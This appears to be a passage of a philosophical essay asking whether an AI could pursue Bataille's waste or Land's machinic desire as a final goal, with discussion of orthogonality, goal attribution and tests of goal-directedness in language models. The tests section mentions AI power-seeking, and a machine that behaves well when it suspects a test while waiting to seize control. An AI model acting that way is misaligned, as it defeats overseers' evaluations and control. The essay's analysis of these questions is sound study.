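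If there is no last period, the machine can always destroy more by waiting until the next one, because the stock will have grown by then. If it keeps waiting for a better date, it never destroys anything.

Bataille's account of nature includes a limit to growth, which we can add to the example by capping the warehouse at 3 units. The machine now saves until the stock reaches 3, in the twelfth period, then destroys whatever won't fit, and finally destroys the 3. Its total is about 5.5. Bataille finds the same order in living things, which use as much of their energy as they can for growth and squander it only when growth is blocked. But the machine would score higher with a second warehouse, so it has a reason to raise the limit.

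The machine destroys everything immediately if its discount factor is below about 0.91. Waiting one period multiplies the stock by 1.1 and the weight given to destroying it by the discount factor, so waiting is better only if the product of the two is greater than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the product is 0.99.

This behaviour is closer to sovereignty. In his chapter on sacrifice, Bataille asks what reason he would have "to keep anything in reserve" if he no longer cared about what was coming. But the machine still gives the future some weight, and it spends only because saving is a bad investment. If growth rises to 20% and the factor stays at 0.9, the product becomes 1.08 and the machine goes back to saving.

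A discount factor of zero would remove this dependence, because the machine would give later periods no weight and so have no reason to wait, whatever the rate of growth. But it could hardly plan either. If carrying the matches to the warehouse takes one period and lighting the fire takes another, it has no reason to carry the matches. The designer could make each period long enough to include both steps, but then the machine would plan within each period and again do one thing for the sake of a later one.

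### Can waste escape being a project?

Bataille saw a version of this trouble in people. The chief who gives a potlatch loses his wealth but gains rank, so he treats his waste as a way of acquiring something. Bataille says he makes "a servile use" of his refusal to be useful. The machine's waste is purer than the chief's in one respect, because its goal doesn't include rank and burning its stock counts just as much with nobody watching. But the undiscounted machine works for 20 periods towards a single moment, and Bataille pities the worker with his bolts for the same reason.

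A machine that predicts accurately would also miss something Bataille thinks essential. He finds sovereign moments in laughter, tears and ecstasy, when what we were expecting "dissolves into NOTHING". If the fire breaks out in period 20 exactly as planned, the machine has met its target, so no expectation has dissolved.

Bataille doesn't claim to have avoided projects himself. He worked on *The Accursed Share* for 18 years and says he wouldn't have written it if he had followed its lesson to the letter. In an earlier book he proposes to get out of the realm of project by means of a project. A machine built on this principle might plan for a while and then give up planning. But it would have to stop maximising to become sovereign, so sovereignty still wouldn't be what it maximised.

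Leaving out the planning doesn't produce sovereignty either. A gas flare at an oil well burns whatever reaches it and has no goals. But Bataille's sovereign knows about work and death and refuses to let them govern him, and a flare can't know or refuse anything. So an AI could maximise expenditure in Bataille's 1933 sense, as an amount of wealth lost for nothing. Sovereignty, which he came to care about more, doesn't seem to be a possible goal for a maximiser.

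### Land and the curse of the sun

Land's *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992) is a book about Bataille and, according to Overy's *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy* (2015), the only monograph Land published while teaching at the University of Warwick. In the book's second chapter, "The curse of the sun", Land adopts Bataille's solar theory and makes it bleaker. He argues that all energy must finally be spent to no purpose, and that only where, when and in what name it is spent remains open.

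Land combines this with Sigmund Freud's idea that life is a detour on the way to death. According to *Compositional Mutations*, Land pictures living things as wanderers in a maze with death at its centre, driven by the sun. Desire becomes "a negative pressure working against the conservation of life". Bataille counted death as one luxury among others and still hoped that people could choose better ways to spend, but Land leaves much less room for that hope.

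He also applies the theory to capitalism. In a passage quoted in Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, he claims that capitalism has never fully existed, because political intervention has always held back the "more nihilistic potentialities of competition". Negarestani criticises this kind of picture in *Drafting the Inhuman* (2013), where he calls the idea that capitalism can both serve human interests and liberate something inhuman a "common romantic trope" among capitalism's philosophical admirers.

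Even if Bataille and Land are right about energy on Earth, it doesn't follow that any particular agent aims at waste. A data centre that draws a megawatt gives off about a megawatt of heat, whether its programs are proving theorems or counting grains of sand. Bataille does sometimes write as if the flow of energy had an aim that people share, for example when he says that human activity "pursues the useless and infinite fulfillment of the universe". But he also says that a man who denies the general movement of energy doesn't alter it in the least. If energy is lost regardless of what anyone wants, its loss can't be evidence of an agent's aims. Effective accelerationists, who want faster technological progress, face the same difficulty when they appeal to thermodynamics for support.

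The theory may still apply to an agent's circumstances, since an agent that tried to accumulate for ever would run into a limit. But Bataille's contrast between life as a whole and the individual suggests that an AI would usually face the individual's problem of scarcity. People and other programs compete for the electricity and chips it needs, so it has good reason to economise even if the biosphere has a surplus of energy.

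## Whose goal is the machinic desire of Deleuze, Guattari and Land?

Bataille set expenditure against production. In *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari (1972) mention his theory in a footnote and treat expenditure as one more kind of production, because they think everything, including desire, is production. The desire they describe also belongs to no one, since it operates before there is a person to have it. Treating this desire, or Land's 1990s version of it, as an AI's final goal therefore requires identifying both a goal and an AI that has it.

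### Desire without lack

Deleuze and Guattari think desire comes before lack. "Desire does not lack anything", they write, and what it produces is real. Philosophers since Plato have mostly thought of desire as a lack, as when a thirsty man wants water because he doesn't have any. Deleuze and Guattari think societies create lack. In a market economy, they say, the dominant class organises wants amid abundance, so that people live in fear of going without.

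Voss (2021), in *On Desire*, describes this desire as a striving that doesn't depend on any particular object, and connects it with both Spinoza and Nietzsche. On Voss's reading of Spinoza, striving is the essence of each individual and has no definite direction of its own, but encounters with other bodies give it one at any given moment.

Deleuze and Guattari credit Immanuel Kant with part of their view, that desire produces its object. Kant defined desire as a power to make an object real by representing it, but he illustrated this with superstitions and fantasies, so the product stayed in the mind. His definition is close to the usual idea of a goal, in which an agent represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. Deleuze and Guattari reject both the representation and the idea that desire is a lack, which leaves a designer with much less to copy.

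Deleuze and Guattari put connected machines in its place, and they insist that the word isn't a metaphor. A machine, in their sense, is a system that interrupts a flow. The breast produces milk, and the mouth interrupts the flow by drawing some of it off. The mouth then passes a flow to the stomach, which interrupts it again, so the mouth is a break for the breast and a source for the stomach. The connections can change, since a mouth can eat, talk or gasp for air. Deleuze and Guattari call these units desiring-machines and equate them with drives. On this account, a baby's hunger is the mouth and the breast working together, and there is no separate wish inside the baby for the milk to satisfy.

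Deleuze and Guattari describe the subject as a leftover, produced last and at the edge of the machine, with no fixed identity, passing from one state to another. Their example is Nietzsche, who wrote during his collapse that he was every name in history. They hold that there was only a series of states, each with a new subject, and deny that a professor called Nietzsche lost his mind and mistook himself for other people. This is hard to accept as a general account of people, most of whom remain the same person long enough to keep commitments such as a lease. Deleuze and Guattari would answer that a fixed subject exists only where there is repression.

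Deleuze and Guattari also come close to ruling out the translation of desiring-production into a final goal. They write that nobody should view the process of production as "a goal or an end in itself", or confuse it with its own endless continuation. They quote the novelist D. H. Lawrence, who complained that people had turned love from a process into a goal. They think that when the process becomes an end in itself, the result is the withdrawn patient of the mental hospital. They use "schizophrenia" for the process when it runs freely and distinguish it from that patient's condition. By their standards, the process would have gone wrong in an AI that pursued desiring-production for its own sake.

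### Loosening and tying down

Land also relied on Deleuze and Guattari's account of capitalism. They say older societies tied flows of land, goods and labour to fixed rules, and they call the loosening of these ties *deterritorialisation*. For example, custom may reserve a pasture for one village's cows. Once somebody encloses the pasture and sells it, the buyer can farm sheep on it, build houses or borrow against it, and the villagers become workers whom anyone can hire. Deleuze and Guattari think capitalism began when money and labour, both freed from such ties, came together.

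But capitalism also *reterritorialises*, or ties things down again. States, nations and families return, and bureaucracies and police forces absorb a growing share of the surplus. For Deleuze and Guattari, capitalism is always approaching a limit at which every tie would dissolve, while holding itself back from reaching it.

In the passage that mattered most to Land, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether the revolutionary path is to withdraw from the world market or to go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process". They lean towards going further, but with a "perhaps". Williams (2013) writes in *Escape Velocities* that Land endorsed going further, while Deleuze and Guattari ended up advising caution.

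### From Freud's death drive to runaway feedback

Sigmund Freud first thought that the nervous system works to get rid of stimulation, or at least to keep it as low as possible, and that people feel rising tension as unpleasant. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), he argued that some tendencies are more primitive than the pursuit of pleasure and independent of it. People who have suffered a trauma, for example, relive it repeatedly although it gives them no pleasure. Freud speculated that living matter tends to return to the inorganic state it came from, a tendency he called the death drive. On this view, the drives for self-preservation only keep an organism on its own route to death, which is why it fights off dangers that would kill it sooner.

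In Freud's account, the nervous system works like a thermostat. Suppose a disturbance raises tension 8 units above its resting level, and the system halves the difference at each step. The difference falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and tension settles. This is negative feedback. If the system doubled the difference instead, it would grow to 16, 32 and 64, which is positive feedback. Both systems multiply the difference by a fixed number, and neither has to represent the level it is heading for.

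In *Machinic Desire* (1993), collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Land treats desire as a machinic flow and capital as a deterritorialising force. He associates negative feedback with reterritorialisation and positive feedback with deterritorialisation. He keeps Freud's term "death drive" but reverses the mechanism by associating it with positive feedback.

In "Circuitries", another essay from *Fanged Noumena*, Land divides circuits into three kinds. A stabilising circuit suppresses change. A short-range runaway circuit grows in a burst and then burns out, much as microphone feedback gets louder until the amplifier reaches its limit. A long-range runaway circuit redesigns itself as it grows. A modest example would be a company that used its chips to design better chips, then used those to design still better ones. Land lists Nietzsche's will to power and Freud's death drive as long-range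 circuits.

Freud's death drive ends in rest, so it looks out of place on this list. Land defends his reading of it in "Making it with Death", where he says the drive isn't a desire for death but a "hydraulic tendency to the dissipation of intensities". He thinks life produces its inventions with no more effort than a river needs to reach the sea.

Dissipation can occur with or without runaway growth. A hurricane grows stronger while it carries heat from the sea into the upper air, but a cup of tea only cools as it loses heat. Even if Freud was right that everything alive is on its way to death, it wouldn't follow that anything is accelerating. Land needs a separate argument for the acceleration, and he gets it from capitalism rather than from Freud.

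Overy makes a related complaint, that Land treats desire and drive as settled concepts, although psychoanalysts and philosophers had argued about both for a century. In *On Nick Land*, Wark (2017) argues that Land replaced Deleuze and Guattari's vitalism (the belief in a creative force of life) with the death drive. In Wark's view, this leads to a version of accelerationism in which capital is the only agent.

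### Capital as the bearer of the process

Land is fairly explicit that the process doesn't belong to individuals. He thinks "greed" is an obsolete psychological category. When a very rich man works to double ten billion dollars, Land sees nothing personal in it, because the man functions as a device by which capital expands. He expects even such people to disappear into automated finance. In "Circuitries", he calls desiring-production "the impersonal pilot of history".

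Land's strangest claim is that the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this would require causes that come after their effects, and Land does say that his circuits pass through outcomes that haven't happened yet. On a milder reading, investors who expect large profits from intelligent machines pay for factories today, and the factories help make the machines possible. The future then affects the present through prices, and Land himself writes that money introduces the future as an abstract quantity. On this reading, though, the expectations belong to the investors, who may want the profits for all sorts of reasons.

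Land also thinks capitalism turns means into ends. Deleuze and Guattari took a version of this idea from Karl Marx, who contrasted two circuits. A weaver sells cloth for £100 and spends the money on food, so money is only a step between the cloth and the food. A manufacturer spends £100 on cotton and wages, sells the yarn for £110, and puts the £110 into the next round. The manufacturer's circuit starts and ends with money, and the yarn is the step in between. In "Making it with Death", Land goes further and describes production for profit as a veneer peeling away from production for the sake of production. In later blog posts, he used the same reversal to argue against the orthogonality thesis.

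The reversal describes money's place in a circuit, not anyone's final goal. The manufacturer may be reinvesting because a competitor will ruin him otherwise, and he may want to stay in business only to support his family. If a pension fund owns the factory, it wants the £10 to pay pensions. Everybody involved could have ordinary final goals while the money kept circulating. A miser, on the other hand, can value money for its own sake in an economy with no capitalists.

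### The dispute about caution

In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the sequel to *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze and Guattari repeatedly warn against dissolving structures too quickly. Someone who breaks them all down at once may die, or may find that they return heavier than before. Land counts such warnings on three successive pages and links them to a change in Deleuze and Guattari's view of Nazism. In 1972, they had classed fascism with the forces that restore order. By 1980, they thought National Socialism was suicidal, a war machine that would destroy its own servants rather than stop. If desire can become suicidal in this way, there is good reason not to release all of it.

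Land replies that this gives every moralist an excuse to tell people they must control their desires or become Nazis. He thinks Nazism was the opposite of letting go. It demanded obedience, constant effort and racial purity, and it persecuted anyone who seemed rootless.

Land is right about the Nazi love of order, but a regime can impose strict order at home and still fight a war to its own ruin, and Deleuze and Guattari were worried about this combination. Their other warnings don't depend on the Nazis. Land may not mind the warning about death, because he takes death as the model for revolution and calls revolution a surrender. But his own theory gives him a reason to care about pace. He distinguishes circuits that redesign themselves from circuits that burn out, and a process that destroys whatever it runs on burns out.

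Williams objects that Land pays too little attention to reterritorialisation. The deregulation of the Thatcher and Reagan years, for instance, came with a return to Victorian family values. Williams also complains that capitalism now produces little except slightly better gadgets, a claim that is less plausible today than it was in 2013. His argument that capitalism may move fast, but only within fixed parameters, above all accumulation for its own sake, has held up better. If he is right, capital has something closer to a constant goal than Land's theory allows, because a circuit that redesigned everything about itself could also redesign its goal.

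### Desire without an object

A final goal has to be about some outcome, but desire in Deleuze and Guattari's sense isn't directed at any particular one. They illustrate this with a table that the poet Henri Michaux described. Its maker, a schizophrenic man, kept adding to it until the top had almost disappeared and nobody could use it as a table. He had no plan, and the table was finished only in the sense that nothing more could be added.

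An observer could summarise the man's behaviour as a preference for more additions. But a designer who built a machine to maximise additions would have given it an object, and one with no special connection to desire. Scoring the amount of flow doesn't help either. A machine that controls a network of pipes would get its best score by leaving every valve open, but Deleuze and Guattari define a machine by its interruptions. If the designer scores interruptions instead, the machine will keep opening and closing the valves.

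Runaway feedback has a direction, in that it increases some quantity, but the quantity differs from case to case. The volume of a howling loudspeaker, the number of infections in an epidemic and the prices in a stock market bubble have only the shape of their growth curve in common. Land writes that machinic desire is "efficient and not aspirational", by which he seems to mean that it produces effects without aiming at anything. This describes a tendency well, but it comes close to denying that machinic desire is a goal.

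### Adding up the drives

A utility function belongs to an agent, and Deleuze and Guattari offer a crowd of drives with no agent in charge of them. One could try to build the agent out of the drives. Suppose a robot can do one of three things in the next hour: recharge its battery (x), explore (y) or repair itself (z). It has three drives, which rank the options differently:

- The drive for energy ranks them x > y > z.
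- The drive for novelty ranks them y > z > x.
- The drive for upkeep ranks them z > x > y.

If the robot settles each comparison by majority vote, every result is two to one. Energy and upkeep vote for recharging over exploring, energy and novelty for exploring over repairing, and novelty and upkeep for repairing over recharging. The robot as a whole therefore prefers recharging to exploring, exploring to repairing, and repairing to recharging.

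No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give x a higher number than y, y a higher number than z, and z a higher number than x, so x would need a higher number than itself. The inconsistency comes from the voting, since each drive's own preferences are consistent. The robot's choice would also depend on the order in which it happened to be wired to compare the options. If it compares two first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

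The obvious reply is that the robot shouldn't take a vote, because voting ignores how strongly each drive favours an option. If those strengths can be compared across drives, the robot can add them up instead.

| Drive | Recharge (x) | Explore (y) | Repair (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Novelty | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Upkeep | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| **Total if novelty counts double** | 14 | 16 | 11 |

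The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put recharging first, exploring second and repairing third. There is no cycle, and the totals are a utility function. This answers the objection for any machine whose drives have a common scale. An engineer can write the weights into the program. If the three drives pull on the same motor, the engineer can measure the pulls.

As with the shipping company's scores, the result depends on the weights. If novelty counts double, the robot goes exploring. Voss describes Nietzsche's view of the struggle among drives in roughly this way: the strongest drive wins. That rule also needs a common scale, because without one it makes no sense to call energy's 10 stronger than novelty's 6.

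Deleuze and Guattari would probably say that adding up the drives creates the kind of fixed subject that they say desire lacks. An engineer could accept this and still build the robot, but its final goal would be a sum of energy, novelty and upkeep. That sum has no term for desire itself or for power, so even if the drives can be combined, combining them doesn't lead to Land's conclusion.

### A market and the machines in it

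Land's process runs through a whole economy, so it could be real even if no machine in that economy has it as a goal. Suppose fifty delivery companies each put a program in charge, and each program's only final goal is that its company's parcels arrive on time. Whenever a rival gets faster vans, the other programs buy faster vans too and raise prices to pay for them. After ten years, the industry owns several times as much capital as it did at the start, and it is still growing.

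Suppose one of the programs could lend some vans to a rival that would make better use of them. The loan would increase the industry's total capital, but ten of the program's own parcels would be late, so it refuses. A program that wanted capital to accumulate for its own sake, no matter who owned it, would agree. The industry's growth is therefore very weak evidence of what the programs want.

Land's remarks on greed support the same conclusion. If the personal desires of billionaires don't explain the expansion of capital, neither do the desires of the trading programs that replace them. He can't easily call the process impersonal when people carry it out and then treat it as a computer's own motive.

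Deleuze and Guattari might reject the contrast between the system and its members. They write that the wage earner's desire and the capitalist's desire move to the rhythm of "one and the same desire". They reasonably want to explain how people become attached to a system that keeps them weak. But two people can depend on the same flow of money and want different things from it. The worker may want to pay the rent while the capitalist wants a second factory, and a program that manages the payroll may have neither goal.

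Land could answer that by artificial intelligence he means the market as a whole, not individual programs. This fits his texts better, but Lê's prediction was about an autonomous machine that gives up the goals its makers programmed into it, and nobody programmed a goal into the market. The market would also face the robot's difficulty, with companies in place of drives. Prices put the companies' demands on a common scale, but that scale measures how much each company can pay, so a change in who holds the money can change what goal the market appears to have.

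## When does a system's tendency count as its goal?

A market can look as if it wants something that none of the companies in it wants, and so can a river look as if it wants to reach the sea. Water moves to wherever is lower nearby, so when a landslide blocks a valley, the river rises behind it, spills over at the lowest point and carries on towards the sea. Someone who had seen only a map might think the water was trying to get there. But if it runs into a deep basin it stays there, even if the sea is just beyond the rim, whereas a hiker who wanted to reach the sea would climb out. Land's comparison of life's inventions to a river reaching the sea therefore supports at most a claim about a tendency.

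Natural selection is a harder case because its products look designed. Genes that lead their carriers to have more surviving children become more common, and people inherited a liking for sex from ancestors in whom it led to children. Many people now use contraception, and for most of them this isn't a miscalculation about how to spread their genes, because they never wanted to. A man who did want to would donate sperm as often as he could. Selection explains why people want sex, but that doesn't make spreading their genes one of their goals.

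Firms are harder still to judge. Suppose a firm has grown every year for a decade although none of its employees want it to. Each manager hires an assistant to lighten her own load, the assistants need supervisors, and the supervisors want assistants, so the firm grows as a side effect. In a second firm the employees don't want growth either, but the rules set a target of 10% a year, the accountants report any shortfall each quarter, and a manager who misses the target loses her job. When the usual way of growing stops working, somebody has to find another. It seems reasonable to say that the second firm aims at growth even though its employees don't. The two firms could have identical growth figures, so the evidence for this is the way the second firm corrects shortfalls.

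Biologists use the word *teleonomy* for purpose-like behaviour that a mechanism explains. Colin Pittendrigh coined the term in 1958 so that biologists could say a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs without implying that the future eggs cause her to come. Such an explanation leaves open whether the turtle wants anything. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that biologists have explained goal-directed behaviour in bacteria and regenerating flatworms without supposing that anything in them represents a goal. They also cite an experiment on mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If training shaped a neural network to gather resources, its behaviour might be explained in the same way, which would leave open whether the network wants resources,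 as Lê's argument requires.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and goals if we can predict its behavior reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. On this view, a goal doesn't have to be a separate item inside the system. To predict a chess program's next move, we could calculate the movement of electrons in the chip (the physical stance) or work through the code on the assumption that it runs as designed (the design stance). We could also assume that the program wants to win and will find a good move (the intentional stance), which is much quicker and usually works.

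The computer scientist Rich Sutton has applied the idea to AI. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises his view that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, and that a system has a goal when it is useful to think of it as having one. Even a thermostat might then have a goal for someone who knew nothing about its wiring.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. This is probably right about some attributions, but not all attributions are equally good. For example, the claim that a hungry mouse wants to avoid cheese predicts its behavior badly. If one engineer thinks a machine wants power and another thinks it wants paperclips, they may make the same predictions for years, because power helps with making paperclips. But they will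 disagree about what the machine will do if, just before a permanent shutdown, it can either take over the factory or make one last paperclip. Under the intentional stance, their dispute has a fairly clear meaning but is hard to settle.

### Some utility function fits any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising expected utility can't show that a system has goals. He was responding to *coherence arguments*, the usual support for the claim that intelligent agents maximise expected utility and so must have goals. According to these arguments, an agent does best to assign consistent numbers to whatever it cares about and maximise the expected total. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts that others had noticed the problem before Shah, and gives the example of a creature that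 only twitches.

Suppose a robot arm twitches left or right three times. It has eight possible histories, and it happens to go left, left, right. If we assign that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0, the arm has achieved the highest possible utility. If it had gone right, left, right, a different function would have fitted just as well. The function records what the arm did in the form of a preference, and we could write one for a river or a stone.

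The same trick works for the robot that preferred recharging to exploring, exploring to repairing, and repairing to recharging. We can describe the outcomes more finely, so that recharging when it could have explored is one outcome and recharging when it could have repaired itself is another. If we assign a value of 1 to the three of these six outcomes that the robot chooses and 0 to the three it rejects, its preferences are no longer inconsistent.

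So if Lê or anyone else showed that all advanced machines maximise utility, we would learn nothing about whether they want power. We wouldn't even know that they want anything in the ordinary sense.

AI Impacts nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results. A delivery robot that burns fuel driving in circles then has a reason to stop, and if its makers score it on parcels delivered, training will tend to remove the circling. But the force in these cases comes from the robot's concern with results or from the makers' scoring, and the coherence theorems supply neither.

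The claim that a system maximises utility becomes informative once somebody restricts the utility function in advance. For example, "This machine maximises the number of paperclips in existence next January" is short, describes an outcome, and could be shown false tomorrow.

### Different beliefs, same choice

Even an observer who considers only sensible utility functions faces a second problem, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values, and a change in either can cancel the effect of a change in the other. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this *belief–value duality*.

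Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella and thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. With the umbrella, her utility is 6 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Without it, her utility is 0 if it rains and 9 if it stays dry. Her neighbour thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, giving it a probability of 2/3, but cares half as much about everything that happens in the rain.

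| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5 |
| Her neighbour | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 4 = 3.33 | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 9 = 3 |

Both take the umbrella. The neighbour's totals are exactly two thirds of the woman's, so they come in the same order. They will also make the same choice in any other decision that depends on the weather.

An observer can't tell them apart by offering them bets. Both would regard a bet that pays a pound in rain and costs a pound in dry weather as fair, because the neighbour's odds on rain are double the woman's, but the neighbour values a pound in the rain half as much. A weather forecast wouldn't help either, because if both update correctly, the neighbour's odds will still be double the woman's. The observer has to assume something about them, such as that both have beliefs that match the weather records, or that a pound is worth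 the same to them in any weather.

Taylor extends the point by suggesting that we could describe all agents as maximising the same quantity, U, and attribute every difference between them to their beliefs about what raises U. A paperclip maximiser would then be an agent that is certain paperclips raise U. Someone could similarly declare that every agent wants power and that agents disagree only about what power consists of. This would make Lê's conclusion true by relabelling, without changing what any machine does.

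Some theorists do without the utility function. *probability is real and value is complex*, an earlier discussion of the duality, suggests that an agent can simply estimate how good each event would be, without deriving those estimates from a separate utility function.

The duality also makes it hard to tell ends from means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may prefer ice cream but believe that vegetables will keep her healthy. Common methods for learning people's goals from their choices can't distinguish between these explanations, and the paper shows that in some environments an assistant that mistakes a means for an end produces very bad outcomes. Similarly, someone who sees a machine buying computer chips can't tell from that alone whether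 acquiring chips is its final goal or a means to another.

### Tests for a goal

Comparing a system's choices in different circumstances can often show whether it pursues something as an end or as a means, which a single choice can't. The obvious test is to make the behaviour useless and see whether it continues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs.

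This is roughly what we would expect if the key was mainly a means, but the 17% needs explaining. Of the moves that weren't optimal, 75% were towards the useless key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key that lay on one of them in 67% of runs. It might have valued keys slightly for their own sake. Perhaps more likely, it had learned from games and stories that keys are worth having, or took the key as a hint because the prompt explained what keys and doors were. Persistence isn't enough by itself to show a final goal, because it can also come from habit, as when a man flicks the light switch during a power cut.

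We can usually tell a goal from a habit by what a system does when its normal means stop working. If the boiler breaks down, a thermostat keeps sending the same signal, whereas a person who is cold will try the boiler, then light a fire, then go to a neighbour's house. When an agent tries many different things that have only their result in common, that is good evidence that the result is its goal. We would therefore expect a machine that wanted power for its own sake to look for influence in other ways if it could no longer buy chips, even if nothing else it wanted depended on the outcome.

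Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent may have a goal and be bad at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do given its abilities. The score is 0 for random performance and 1 for full use of those abilities. Suppose random stacking produces a tower 2 blocks high, and a model that measures poorly could build one 10 blocks high at best. If it builds one 8 blocks high, it has covered 6 of the 8 blocks between random and best, so it scores 0.75. The score separates effort from skill on an assigned task, but it doesn't show whether the tower is the model's final goal or a means to something else.

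Testing which substitutes a system accepts can help identify its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese would accept a different piece, cream cheese, or the protein alone. If any food will do, the mouse was probably after food. For a machine that seems to want power, the substitute would be whatever the power is supposedly for. Suppose a trustworthy firm offers a machine all the paperclips it could ever have made if it gives up its factories. A paperclip maximiser would accept. A machine that refuses this offer, and similar offers for every other product, looks much more like what Lê describes.

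Rajcic and Søgaard use their questions to make the sceptical point that a goal can always be described more finely. The mouse might want cheese, or cheese today, or cheese that no other mouse gets, and no list of experiments will rule out every alternative. But the argument with Lê only requires knowing whether control still matters to a machine when control brings it nothing else, and we can know that without a complete description of the machine's goal.

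Power is still unusually hard to test for as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse near a black hole, which ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so aiming for the hole and wandering at random look the same. An experiment has to offer choices that lead to different results under the different hypotheses. Because power is useful for nearly everything, most situations don't offer such choices. The exceptions, such as imminent shutdown or a perfectly reliable supplier, are strange, and the machine has to believe they are real. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system with misaligned goals could behave well when that served its purposes, so a machine that suspected a test might choose the paperclips and wait to pursue power.

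Looking inside the system could help. By reading GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal square, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions mostly fitted the map. A river reaches the sea without any such map or plans. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than guessing. The results don't contradict each other, since one team looked at activity during a task and the other at stored weights. Even a map that includes the goal square doesn't show whether the model values reaching the square or is heading there for some other reason.

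The tests may also give mixed results. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and must rely on compromises and sometimes chance. It also argues that truly intelligent machines would have to be similarly flexible. If so, a machine might sometimes choose the factory and sometimes the paperclip, with no hidden ranking behind its choices.

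### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

All these tests assume that an agent's values are distinct from its beliefs and its reasoning. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports this assumption with a simple argument. Minds that are very good at predicting will make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to predict, but being very good at steering doesn't require them to steer toward the same outcome.

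In 2024 Taylor rejected both the strong form of orthogonality and the *diagonality thesis*, which says that agents' final goals tend to converge on a single point as their intelligence increases. She formulated the diagonality thesis from the work of Land, who writes of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals but never states a precise thesis. Her own *obliqueness thesis* is that agents don't tend to split neatly into a part that converges with intelligence, as beliefs are supposed to, and a part that intelligence doesn't affect, as values are supposed to be. Some parts change as the agent gets smarter without all ending up in the same place.

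Her argument from bounded rationality starts from the fact that nobody can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world. Limited agents use shortcuts, and their preferences are often inconsistent. The robot with the cycle of preferences might give up a little battery charge to swap repairing for exploring, a little more to swap exploring for recharging, and a little more to swap recharging for repairing, which is where it began. If it cares about where it ends up and is clever enough to notice the cycle, it will want to make its preferences consistent. Its values then change because it has become more intelligent, which is hard to explain if strong orthogonality is true.

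But intelligence doesn't determine which ranking the robot ends up with. It can break the cycle in three places, which puts recharging, exploring or repairing at the top. Each resulting ranking matches the one that one of its drives already had. This is a small example of obliqueness, because the robot has to change but could go in any of three directions, none of them towards power.

Taylor's more technical example is *logical induction*, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Many programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. The procedure may end up assigning almost any probability to statements that can never be proved or disproved, so these look like free choices of value. But it is hard to know in advance which statements they are, and their probabilities all shift as the procedure makes them consistent with one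 another. Taylor therefore doubts that we can identify a part of a reasoner that further thinking will leave unchanged.

Taylor also argues from changes in *ontology*, an agent's account of what exists. A smarter agent may discover that the thing its goal is about doesn't exist in the form it assumed. Suppose a machine's goal is to make a bell on Earth and a bell on Mars ring at the same moment. In Newton's physics, this is a definite instruction. In Einstein's, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving, so the machine has to choose an observer, and its goal doesn't specify one. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into a new ontology.

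### How much survives the replies?

Defenders of orthogonality can answer that the machine keeps its goal and reinterprets it as faithfully as possible. Among observers moving at ordinary speeds in the solar system, the disagreement about the bells comes to a fraction of a second. Physics students don't usually lose their taste in music when they learn quantum mechanics. This reply is good when a new understanding of the world mostly adds detail to the old one, but weaker when it removes something the goal depended on, as when a monk who has devoted his life to God stops believing in him. Reinterpreting a goal "as faithfully as possible" also requires a standard of faithfulness, and two agents could reasonably use different ones.

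A second reply is that Taylor's arguments concern which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural or likely. They leave the weak form of orthogonality largely intact, because a designer could in principle start with good physics and state the goal in those terms. Taylor doubts even the weak form, arguing that badly inconsistent values limit how intelligent an agent can be. That would exclude some chaotic sets of values, but not a consistent desire for paperclips. An earlier essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), accepts that the space of possible minds is huge but argues that the thesis is still too strong, since a possible mind needn't be stable. This seems the better objection, though it requires evidence about particular kinds of mind.

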